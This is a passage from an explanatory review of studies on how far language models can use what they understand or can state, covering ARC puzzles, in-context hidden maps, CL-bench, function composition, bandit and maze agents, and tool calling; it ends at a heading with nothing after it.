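The two self-marking tests also rank models differently. The reasoning model o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples, but it gave unexpected grades 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. The LessWrong post notes a similar mismatch in other reasoning models and asks for an explanation. Finding a planted error in a full answer may be much harder than recognising a short example, in which case the second test partly measures skill at checking work.

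### Newer models and unfamiliar rules

The closest follow-up on 2026 models replaces textbook concepts with visual rules. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used 400 puzzles from ARC, a collection in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, mostly at low reasoning settings. Besides solving the puzzles, the models had to do five things with each rule:

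- define it as a working computer program
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- create a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score, yet it passed all five tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax. On 50 puzzles the team made for the study, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

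Any solver that makes occasional mistakes is less likely to pass five tests than one. With a 90% chance on each and independent errors, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore compared giving five different tasks with repeating one task, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. The five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and a single task given five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of creating a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of GPT-5.4's failures on these puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating one task would also have revealed.

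Beger and colleagues also adapted the potemkin analysis. They selected cases where a model's program worked on the puzzle's own examples, and checked whether the program agreed with the model's answers on other tasks. It agreed with 99.1% of right answers but only 21.1% of wrong ones, so most wrong answers did not come from faithfully following a subtly flawed program. The 21.1% figure covers only wrong answers, so it does not mean that models contradicted their own rule 79% of the time. Calculating a conditional failure rate would also require the number of right and wrong answers.

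A model may also contradict its own program because it inferred a different rule the second time, rather than because it failed to use the first one. Each task began in a new session, so the model couldn't see its program and had to infer the rule again from examples that often fit several rules. Showing the model its program before the other tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

On the 50 new puzzles, defining the rule was the hardest task for every model, with success rates of 6% to 25%, compared with 29% to 71% for working backwards. Part of the difference comes from the marking, since a program had to be right on many grids and a backwards answer on only one. The success rates for defining the rule were also far below the 94.2% for definitions in the earlier study. Definitions of haikus and Nash equilibria are in many textbooks, which may be why models could supply them.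 *PotARCin* did not reuse the 32 original concepts, so it doesn't show whether newer models still misapply them.

### When production outruns understanding

The gap can also run the other way, so that a model writes something good and then fails a comprehension test on it. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that this is typical of models and unusual in people. For a task t, let g measure how well someone produces answers and u how well they understand them. The hypothesis is:

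g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In words, a person who produces answers as good as the model's will understand them better, by more than some margin ε.

West and colleagues first compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. For the human comparison, paid online workers did the choosing tasks, and the writing scores came from answers people had originally written for the datasets. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than them at choosing, and on 7 of those both models did. GPT-4's accuracy at choosing depended heavily on the wrong options. On a news summarising task, it picked the right summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were plainly off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

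West and colleagues then asked the models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. For the language tasks, the researchers kept only writing that people had judged correct, so this part of the study measures how often a model fails the comprehension question after passing the use task, which is the reverse of the conditional failure rate.

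As in the potemkin study, part of the human comparison is untested. West and colleagues assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing. They did have people answer questions about the models' texts, and the people were more accurate than the models that wrote the texts.

The scores for writing and choosing are also hard to compare. Workers judged whether a written answer was acceptable, while a choice had to match a single correct option. Workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to people's because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant. If style also influenced their judgements of correctness, the models' writing scores were too high.

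West and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies in which models found mistakes, including invented content, in their own output and used their own criticism to improve it. To do this, a model must sometimes recognise an error that it couldn't avoid making, as GPT-4o apparently did with its rhymes.

In the potemkin results, the seven models classified game theory examples fairly well but usually failed to construct them. With psychological biases, they wrote acceptable examples about 84% of the time but misjudged 35% of the Reddit posts. Some of that difference may arise because the posts' labels are disputable, and some because a model writing its own example can choose an obvious one.

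## Can a model use what it has just read in a new task?

Training data usually includes thousands of haikus, so a model's mistakes with haikus are weak evidence about how it handles something it has just read. Testing that requires content that appears only in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues created such content by arranging unrelated words on a hidden map, then checked whether language models could use the map after learning it from the text.

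### Learning a map from a list of words

Each cell of a four-by-four grid contains an everyday word, such as "city", "lamp" or "wing". A program starts in one cell and moves at random to a neighbouring cell, hundreds of times, writing down the word in each cell it reaches. The model receives only the list of words. Because words from neighbouring cells keep appearing side by side, a long list contains enough information to reconstruct the grid, apart from which way up it is.

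Lepori and colleagues used grids and straight lines, each in sizes of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, they listed randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one version of OLMo 2, all models whose activations researchers can inspect. They averaged each word's activations over a stretch of the list and compared the averages in two ways.

The first measure, Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours on the map have similar activations:

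E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² ÷ Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activations of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum therefore adds up the squared distances between neighbours, and the second does the same for all pairs of words.

The second measure, distance correlation, also takes account of words that are further apart:

D = Corr(‖h_i − h_j‖, d_ij)

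where d_ij is the number of steps between the two words on the map. It is high when words that are far apart on the map also have very different activations.

Suppose that the map is a line of three words, A–B–C, and that each word's activations consist of a single number.

| Activations | Dirichlet energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 | (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33 | 1 |
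| A = 0, B = 2, C = 1 | (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.83 | −0.5 |

The activations in the first row are in the same order as the words on the line. Those in the second row are not, so the energy is higher and the correlation is lower.

The energy generally fell and the correlation rose as the models read more of the list, which means their activations came to mirror the map. Park and colleagues had already found this in 2025. In a few combinations of model and map, however, the pattern formed early and then deteriorated.

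Lepori and colleagues did not ask these four models any questions about the map. They inferred from the activations that the models had taken it in, so their results can't give a conditional failure rate. The results can show whether a model uses a map that its activations contain.

### Continuing the list after an interval

One simple way to use the map is to continue the walk by giving any neighbour of the last word. Lepori and colleagues set this task in two ways. In one, they placed the list in the model's own reply, so the model only had to add another word. In the other, they placed the list in the user's message and told the model to give the next word, so a few formatting markers came between the end of the list and the model's answer.

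The experiment used 1,000 random arrangements of words for each model and map. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour when they continued the list directly, but struggled after the interval. The map in the activations was about equally good in both conditions, and if anything slightly better after the interval, so its quality doesn't explain the difference. Longer lists didn't help.

However, success at continuing the list directly is not strong evidence that a model uses the map. Every word that has followed "city" earlier in the list is a neighbour of "city", so a model can give a valid answer by copying one of them. Copying would also work after the interval, so it doesn't explain the drop in performance. The models may have been unable to retrieve either the map or the earlier pairs. They may also have had trouble with the instruction, since answering a user differs from extending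 a list. Larger models did better. Of four leading models from 2025 that Lepori and colleagues also tested, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did well after the interval.

### Applying the map to a new rule

The second experiment is harder to pass by copying. After the list, the model sees pairs of words that follow an unstated rule. For example, each word might be paired with the word two cells below it on the grid. The model then gets a new word and must supply its partner. Lepori and colleagues call this task adaptive world modelling. The model must use the pairs to work out a rule that only makes sense in terms of the map, then apply it to a different part of the map.

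Some versions of the rule moved only one step. In these, the partner is always a neighbour, so a model can still use the simple shortcut of picking one of the word's neighbours at random. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The first has only one neighbour, so the guess must be right. The other 14 have two each, so a guess is right half the time. The expected score is therefore (1 + 14 × ½) ÷ 15, or 53.3%. The same strategy would score 52.1% on the longer line, 33.3% on the smaller grid and 31.2% on the larger one.

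All four open models did poorly overall. They reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. With the one-step rule, this is only slightly better than picking a random neighbour.

The 40% score on the two-step rule is not far above what a model could get without knowing anything about the map. Picking a neighbour never works for this rule, but ruling out words that have already been used can. The 4-by-4 grid contains only eight pairs that are two steps apart in the right direction, and the prompt showed six of them. Those six pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a model that picked one of the three remaining words would be right a third of the time.

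The models might also have failed because they couldn't work out a rule from examples. To check this, Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of each word in the grid, then showed them the same kind of pairs. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so trouble learning rules can't fully explain the failures. But the description also supplied numbers, and adding two to a coordinate may be easier than finding a word two cells away on a map that exists only in the model's activations.

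The activations suggest that the models formed a map while reading but did not fully carry it over to the part of the prompt where they needed it. The activations for "city" reflected its place on the map less well when the word appeared again in the pairs than when it appeared in the list.

### Leading models and the same task

Lepori and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which can reason at length before answering. Some of these models did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

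When the researchers described the grid outright, both Gemini models solved almost every problem. The models could evidently work out the rule and apply it, so their difficulty was with the map. The researchers could not inspect these models' activations, so they tested comprehension by showing the models a walk and asking them to describe the structure behind it. The models did fairly well on this test.

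The marking was lenient, though, because another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro checked only whether the answer mentioned a grid of the right size. A model could pass by recognising a 4-by-4 grid without locating any of the words on it, and it would then fail the two-step rule because it lacked their positions. Telling the models the grid's size, and that the pairs linked positions on it, improved their scores but did not make them perfect. A better comprehension test would check which pairs of words a model can identify as neighbours, because the rule requires that information.

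Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when the researchers cut its reasoning to a minimum, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning, especially when continuing lists of pairs. Lepori and colleagues speculate that writing out a faulty chain of thought may keep a model from using an otherwise usable map in its activations.

### Showing a model how to use the map

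The models may not have realised that the pairs had anything to do with the list, like the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think of it when they saw the tumour problem. Lepori and colleagues tested this by starting the prompt with solved examples of the whole task, each with its own walk and pairs. The examples all used the same map as the question, with the same words in the same places, and they did not help much.

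Later work had more success. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 solved examples, with the words in different places each time. They tested nine models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. In the main experiments, three sizes of Qwen3 had to apply a rule of moving two steps to the right on five kinds of map. Solved examples improved accuracy for all three sizes and on all five maps, although each further example helped less. Even examples from a map of a different shape helped.

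A probe could identify which words were neighbours on the map about equally well however many examples the prompt contained, so the examples did not make the map any clearer. They did change how the activations encoded it. A probe trained on prompts without examples did not work well on prompts with them, and the reverse was also true.

Matsutani and colleagues then used ablation to test whether the models relied on the map more when the prompt contained solved examples. They removed the part of the activations that encoded the map and, for comparison, a random part of the same size. Removing the map did more damage than removing the random part, and the difference was larger with solved examples. The models apparently already had the map without the examples, and used it more once they had seen how the task worked.

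Greater use of the map may not explain the whole improvement. A model can also learn shortcuts from a series of solved problems. Matsutani and colleagues mention elimination, for example, which means ruling out words that have already appeared. The success of examples from maps of other shapes fits both explanations, because a model could learn from them either to consult the map or to eliminate words.

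Solved examples also helped on more practical tasks, including choosing the next action on an unfamiliar website and predicting a legal move in Othello. On ARC puzzles, the models earned partial credit for each correctly coloured square. That measure is generous, because copying the input grid would score 51% on the first set of puzzles and 57% on the second. None of these tasks included a separate check that the model had understood the website, board or puzzle.

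### New rules in long documents

Hidden maps are artificial, and people mostly want models to use information that a document states openly. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or adapt 500 texts containing information that was unlikely to be in models' training data. The texts include the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product and the syntax of a made-up programming language. The experts also wrote 1,899 tasks that require this information, such as deciding a court case under the invented laws. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

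Given the texts, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Giving GPT-5.1 more time to reason raised its score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

These low scores are partly due to strict marking. Each task has about 17 criteria on average, and a response has to meet all of them, so occasional slips are even more likely to cause a failure than in the five-task ARC test. Some criteria concern the format of the answer. Dou and colleagues found format errors in 35% of GPT-5.1's failed responses, often alongside other mistakes.

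The other two main categories of error are more relevant to the gap between understanding a text and using it. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the text in 55% of its failures and applied something wrongly in 62%. A response could do both. Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore less of the text, but all of them misapplied it in at least 60% of their failures.

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material using the documentation for a drone system. The user asked it to call a function that would bypass the safety checks. The model noticed that the documentation contained no such function and refused. It then wrote a safer plan but left out the function for requesting airspace, which the documentation described as mandatory. It also didn't fill in which drone to send and where, although the user had specified both.

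The model had evidently read the documentation closely enough to recognise that a function did not exist. It is less clear whether the model understood the airspace rule but didn't apply it, or overlooked it. A comprehension question about airspace requests would distinguish the two. Without such questions, the error categories describe what was wrong with a response but can't establish how often models understood a rule they failed to use.

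The results suggest that success depends on what the model has to do with the information. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying explicit legal rules. Most did worse when they had to give legal advice, which required them to assess evidence and judge how the law applied to a complicated situation. For Qwen 3 Max, the difference was more than 25 percentage points. The two groups of tasks used different texts, however, which may explain some of the difference.

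Models did worst on tasks that required working out laws from experimental data or acting within a simulated environment, solving only 11.8% of them on average. A model that fails one of these tasks may never have worked out the law, in which case it had no understanding of the law to use.

### Reading while doing something else

A model can also fail a comprehension question that it would normally pass. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked models about sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". The question might be whether the bartender blended the cocktail. The correct answer is no, but a reader who relies on what usually happens in bars will say yes.

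Each model answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, it read the sentence normally. In the second, the sentence had sums mixed into it, with a number or symbol after each word, and the model was told to ignore them. In the third, it saw the same mixture but also had to solve the sums.

Emura and Sugawara kept only the types of sentence on which a model had scored at least 80% in the first condition, so the model had shown it could understand them when it had nothing else to do. They also discarded trials where the model got the sums wrong, so that it couldn't do well on the questions by neglecting the arithmetic.

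Having to solve the sums hurt GPT-4o most clearly. On four of the six sentence types, it was less accurate about implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums than in either of the other conditions. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed a similar pattern, but their scores remained close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 usually did worse when the sums were present, even if they were supposed to ignore them, and solving them made no significant further difference.

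The mistakes were especially common in sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where the main words are in a plausible order and only the word "to" makes the meaning strange. The affected models seem to have relied more on the main words and on their knowledge of the world when they also had sums to solve.

People showed a similar tendency. Emura and Sugawara gave an easier version to 33 participants, 14 of whom met the criteria for inclusion. These 14 were less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, by 2.5 percentage points when they read normally and by 6.4 points when they also solved sums. Because there were so few participants, the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

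Emura and Sugawara interpret the results as evidence that models, like people, have limited resources to divide between tasks. The test's design could also explain the results. The instructions were to prioritize the quality of the arithmetic over the question, so a model that neglected the sentence was partly following them. The models also had to write out the answers to the sums first, which put more text between the sentence and the answer to the question. An evaluator could test these explanations by changing the priority in the instructions and by having the model answer the question first.

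Whichever of these explanations is right, the practical concern for anyone relying on a comprehension score is that a model might correctly describe who did what to whom in a short test, then get it wrong when filling in a form about the same incident. Newer models may be less prone to this, since even o3-mini and o4-mini, from early 2025, were barely affected.

### Combining two facts

A delivery plan usually depends on more than one fact, such as the bridge closure and the lack of any other route to the depot. A model might answer questions about each fact correctly and still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues documented this in the GPT-3 family in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap.

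In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested newer models on 18 tasks. Each task takes a starting point x and applies two steps, f and then g, to reach the answer g(f(x)). For example, x could be the film *Cape Fear*, f(x) its director, Martin Scorsese, and g(f(x)) the year he was born, 1942. In other tasks, the model had to find the opposite of a word and translate it, or add 100 to a number and double the result.

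The models answered three separate questions for each example: the first step, the second step and the combination. The gap is then:

compositionality gap = (both steps right, combination wrong) ÷ (both steps right)

This is a conditional failure rate with two comprehension questions instead of one. For a small version of Llama 3, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each.

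| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the benefit of increasing size diminished. Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

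It makes sense that reasoning models would do better. Once a model has written "Martin Scorsese" in its chain of thought, it only has to answer a question it can already answer when asked separately. A model that answers at once must do both steps without writing them out, if it goes through the first step at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about crediting reasoning for o4-mini's result, because OpenAI has published little about how the model differs from GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's smaller improvement shows that reasoning doesn't always close the gap.

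Some of the failures may have a simpler cause, which is that the model did not work out what the task was. In the main experiments, the prompt gave ten solved examples and then the question, without explaining the task. A model that sees book titles followed by years has to infer that the years are when the authors were born and not, say, when the books were published. It could fail to infer this even if it could easily combine the two facts once it knew what to look for.

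These tasks also differ from the bridge example because most of the facts come from the model's training, whereas the dispatcher's model would have both facts in its prompt. The gap could be larger or smaller for facts in a prompt.

### Facts from training and facts in the prompt

A model may be able to use a fact from its training in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reports this for models trained further on invented facts, such as the name of a fictional composer followed by a description of his work. The models could then give the description when asked about the name, but when asked who fitted the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

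Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. People describe Tom Cruise's mother as his mother far more often than they describe him as her son, so the gap could partly reflect how often each version appears in the training data. The experiments with invented facts avoid that problem because the researchers controlled the data. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores aren't reliable estimates for current models.

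When the same kind of statement was in the prompt, models could reverse it. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues compared the two conditions more closely by giving models the same information either in further training or in the prompt. Overall, the models could use it more flexibly for reversals and simple logical deductions when it was in the prompt. There were exceptions. For example, models could reverse facts learned in training when those facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Further training also worked better when the researchers first had a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and then added those inferences to the training data.

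An evaluator should therefore be careful about applying results for one kind of knowledge to the other. The reversal curse is not evidence that a model will fail to reverse a sentence it has just read. A model that can reverse the closure notice in its prompt, by naming the bridge that closes at 6 p.m., might also fail if it had seen the notice only in training.

The experiments with hidden maps show that putting information in the prompt isn't enough by itself for a model to use it in a new task. It also seems to matter whether the prompt states the information or leaves the model to infer it. The Gemini models solved almost every problem when the prompt described the grid, but did poorly when they had to infer it from a walk.

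### How much survives a change of language

Sometimes most of a model's ability does carry over, as when da Silva and Eicher gave models the same articles in different languages. Unlike the hidden-map experiments, their test changed the form of the text but kept the task the same. Their main comparison used the harder questions, which require inference or interpretation. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer.

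Most of the drop in the average score occurred between English articles (0.456) and Portuguese ones (0.395). Across 16 other languages, including Nepali, Samoan and Amharic, the average was only about 0.016, or 4%, lower than for Portuguese, even though many of these languages have little text available for training.

Part of the difference between English and Portuguese may come from the scoring. The reference answers were in English, and a model had written many of them from the English article. A model reading that article could therefore score well by reusing its words, while a model reading the Portuguese version had to translate and might choose a synonym. Da Silva and Eicher acknowledge that this kind of score can penalise correct paraphrases. The comparison between Portuguese and the other languages is less vulnerable to this problem because the model has to translate in both cases.

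However, the scoring probably doesn't explain all of the loss. People compared pairs of answers without knowing which language the model had read. When they had a preference, they chose the answer based on the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time. This is modest support, because their ratings of individual answers agreed poorly. The gap was present in all five models, and Da Silva and Eicher describe it as systematic.

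The averages also hide differences that matter to individual users. Languages with fewer digital resources generally had larger gaps, although Swahili's was smaller than Portuguese's. The overall gap relative to English was 0.078 for model-generated questions, but 0.152 for questions that people had written to guide readers through the articles. Using only the generated questions would therefore have made the gap look about half as large as using only the human-written ones.

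## Do models act on what they can correctly state?

Acting on a fact usually takes more than answering a question about it. The model has to notice that the fact matters, weigh it against other aims and choose what to do, and it can fail at any of these steps. Researchers have looked for such failures in games, software tool use, answers to faulty questions and medical decisions.

### Calculating one move and making another

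Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the "knowing-doing gap", a term they credit to Paglieri and colleagues (2024) and Ruoss and colleagues (2024). They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard gambling problem. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several coloured buttons, each with a different average reward. It isn't told these averages, so it must balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying the others.

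A well-known algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), handles this by scoring every button and pressing the one with the highest score. In a common version, the score is:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses. The algorithm tries each button once before it uses the formula.

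Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. The model's calculation ranked the right button first in 87% of cases, but after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, pressing the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (Their introduction gives this figure as 64%.) The model therefore failed to act on a correct calculation 79% of the time, or 76% if the 21% is a share of all presses.

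A greedy choice can only differ from the best one when the best button is untried. So in most of the failures, the calculation showed that an untried button was best, but the model chose one it had already tried.

This design nearly rules out the lack of a prompt as the reason the model didn't use the content, because the model was told to follow the scores and had just written them down. Inability also looks unlikely, because the same model did almost as well as UCB when the researchers made sure that every button had been tried at the start, so it could choose sensibly once no unknown buttons remained. That leaves the third reason, a disposition to stay with buttons that have already given rewards. Asking the model to name the highest score in its own list before pressing would show whether it can read off the answer at all.

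Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn rewards, on the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. After training, both came closer to the best possible reward, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. Giving the smaller model a bonus during training for each untried button it pressed raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. If disposition is the problem, changing the incentives should have this effect. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones, so the evidence is indirect.

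Written reasoning helped the models explore. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them with written reasoning, while all three sizes tried about 25% without it. But a model that wrote down the right calculation did not always follow it.

### Separating poor information from poor use of it

In the bandit task, the model writes out its calculation, so a researcher can check what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to estimate a model's knowledge from its activations instead. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which had to move through a maze drawn in text, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole maze at every turn, so it had nothing to remember. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move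 at each decision before it did any reasoning.

They estimated the model's beliefs with probes for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible situations in the maze. They inferred the model's preferences from its choices using inverse reinforcement learning. This method gives every situation a value and adjusts the values until the moves that lead to highly valued situations match the moves the model made.

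With both estimates, the researchers could calculate how much value a move gave up. Let V(a) be the value of the situation that move a leads to, and let E be the average over all the situations the model might be in, weighted by its beliefs. The loss then has two parts:

R = max E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen move)]

I = E[max V(a)] − max E[V(a)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value the model loses by not choosing the best move given its beliefs. I is the value of perfect state information, or how much better the model could do if it knew the exact state. Their sum is the expected regret, the average loss compared with the best move in each situation.

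Suppose the probes put the model at A with 75% probability and at B with 25%, and it can go right or up.

| Move | Value at A | Value at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Up | 0 | 4 | 1 |

If the model goes up, R is 3 − 1 = 2, because going right had the higher expected value. If it knew its position, it could always get 4, so I is 4 − 3 = 1. The expected regret is 2 + 1 = 3.

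Across all 3,194 decisions, the averages were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret (R + I) | 0.681 | 0.582 |

R fell by 43%, but expected regret fell by only 15% because the value of I rose. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. In situations left out of the probes' training data, the probes' top prediction was within one step of the model's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

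The model had not necessarily lost track of the maze, because the probes read only the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the move, and by then the activations there may have been mostly about which move to make. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the model directly about its surroundings, and its accuracy was 82.8% before it settled on a move and 83.0% afterwards. Reasoning seems to have improved the moves without giving the model a better picture of the maze.

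### How much depends on the estimated values

R is reliable only if the fitted values accurately describe what the model prefers. If they don't, a move that suits the model's real preferences will look like a failure to act on its beliefs. In situations left out of the fitting, the values correctly predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the first two percentages directly, because the moves made without reasoning were spread much less evenly across the directions. R may also have fallen partly because the preferences were easier to estimate after reasoning.

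The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two sets have no common unit. R's share of the expected regret doesn't depend on the unit, and it also fell, from 69% to 46%. R fell each time Okcu and colleagues repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how strictly the moves follow the values. Neither check shows that the values are right.

As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the shortest route instead of the model's own moves. These values were much easier to recover from the activations. In a related experiment with a four-room maze, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. They take this as a sign that the activations order the possible moves better than the model's behaviour does. However, a shortest-route planner follows a fixed rule, while the model's moves vary somewhat at random, which makes them harder to predict from any information.

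A low R, or small belief-action gap, also doesn't mean that a move was good. A model that consistently preferred the wrong corner of the maze would have a low R but never reach the goal.

The clearest failures in the study don't depend on the fitted values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. It could evidently tell that the wall was there, and avoiding a wall is not hard. But the researchers chose these cases because the move had failed, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. The question also mentioned the wall, which the model may not have considered when choosing its move.

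### What the written reasoning controls

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Early on, it gave its final move an average probability of 0.35. By the last quarter of the reasoning, that average had risen to 0.92. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through.

When the model's preferred move changed, it rarely corrected a mistaken fact at the same time. The researchers asked the model six questions about the current situation at each point, and across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. In the other 95, at least one answer was wrong at some point, so misreading the maze could have contributed.

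Changing the written reasoning had a large effect. When the researchers gave the model one maze together with reasoning it had written about another situation, it gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally chosen only 13% to 17%. Adding even a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct could change its preferred move. This always happened when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it happened in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time. Editing the model's activations was much less effective. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size.

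If a model's move depends this much on the text before it, writing down a relevant fact can plausibly make the model use that fact, and writing down a mistake can mislead the model. But the experiment doesn't show why the model had failed to use facts it could state, because the added sentence specified what to do. A sentence that only mentioned a wall would better test whether the model had overlooked it.

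### Calling a tool, or leaving it alone

Current models often work with tools such as search engines and databases, and have to decide when to use them. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared the tools models listed as necessary with the tools they called. In one condition, a model had to list the tools a task required without carrying it out. In the other, it carried out the task and could call any of the available tools. Some of the 1,076 tasks needed tools throughout, some needed none, such as translation, and some needed them only in part. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of France, and what is today's weather there?" needs a tool only for the weather.

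Li and colleagues report how often each combination of right and wrong judgements and actions occurred, so a conditional failure rate can be calculated. It is the share of tasks on which a model called the wrong set of tools after listing the right one. For three models that they tested both with and without reasoning, the rates are:

| Model | Tools needed: without reasoning | Tools needed: with reasoning | No tools needed: without reasoning | No tools needed: with reasoning |
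|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 4% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 7% | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 6% | 79% | 94% |

When a task required tools, reasoning reduced the failures in all three models and nearly eliminated them in Qwen3-235B. This fits the idea that models have the knowledge but nothing prompts them to use it. The separate question makes a model identify the necessary tools, and a reasoning model can do this on its own before it acts. But DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, still failed on 47% of the tasks where it had listed the right tools.

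Reasoning didn't help when no tools were needed. The 22% for Qwen3-235B is weak evidence of an exception, because without reasoning the model correctly judged that no tool was needed on only 8% of these tasks, or about 32 of them. With reasoning, it judged this correctly three times as often but usually called a tool anyway. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, called a tool on 67% of the tasks where it had correctly said that none was needed.

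The unnecessary tool calls seem to reflect a disposition rather than an inability, since leaving a tool alone requires no skill. Training may have taught the models to use whatever tools a user supplies, or to check answers they could have given from memory, and both habits can be sensible. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, although it nearly always called some. An evaluator could test this explanation by telling the models that every call costs money and seeing whether the unnecessary calls stop.

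The mixed tasks also show that a failure under this definition need not harm the result. GPT-5.5 called the wrong set of tools on 81% of the mixed tasks where it had listed the right ones, but another model, acting as judge, rated 85% of all the mixed tasks as completed. A language model labelled the tools each task required by following a set of rules, and people who relabelled a sample agreed with about 90% of its labels.

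### Answering questions that have no answer

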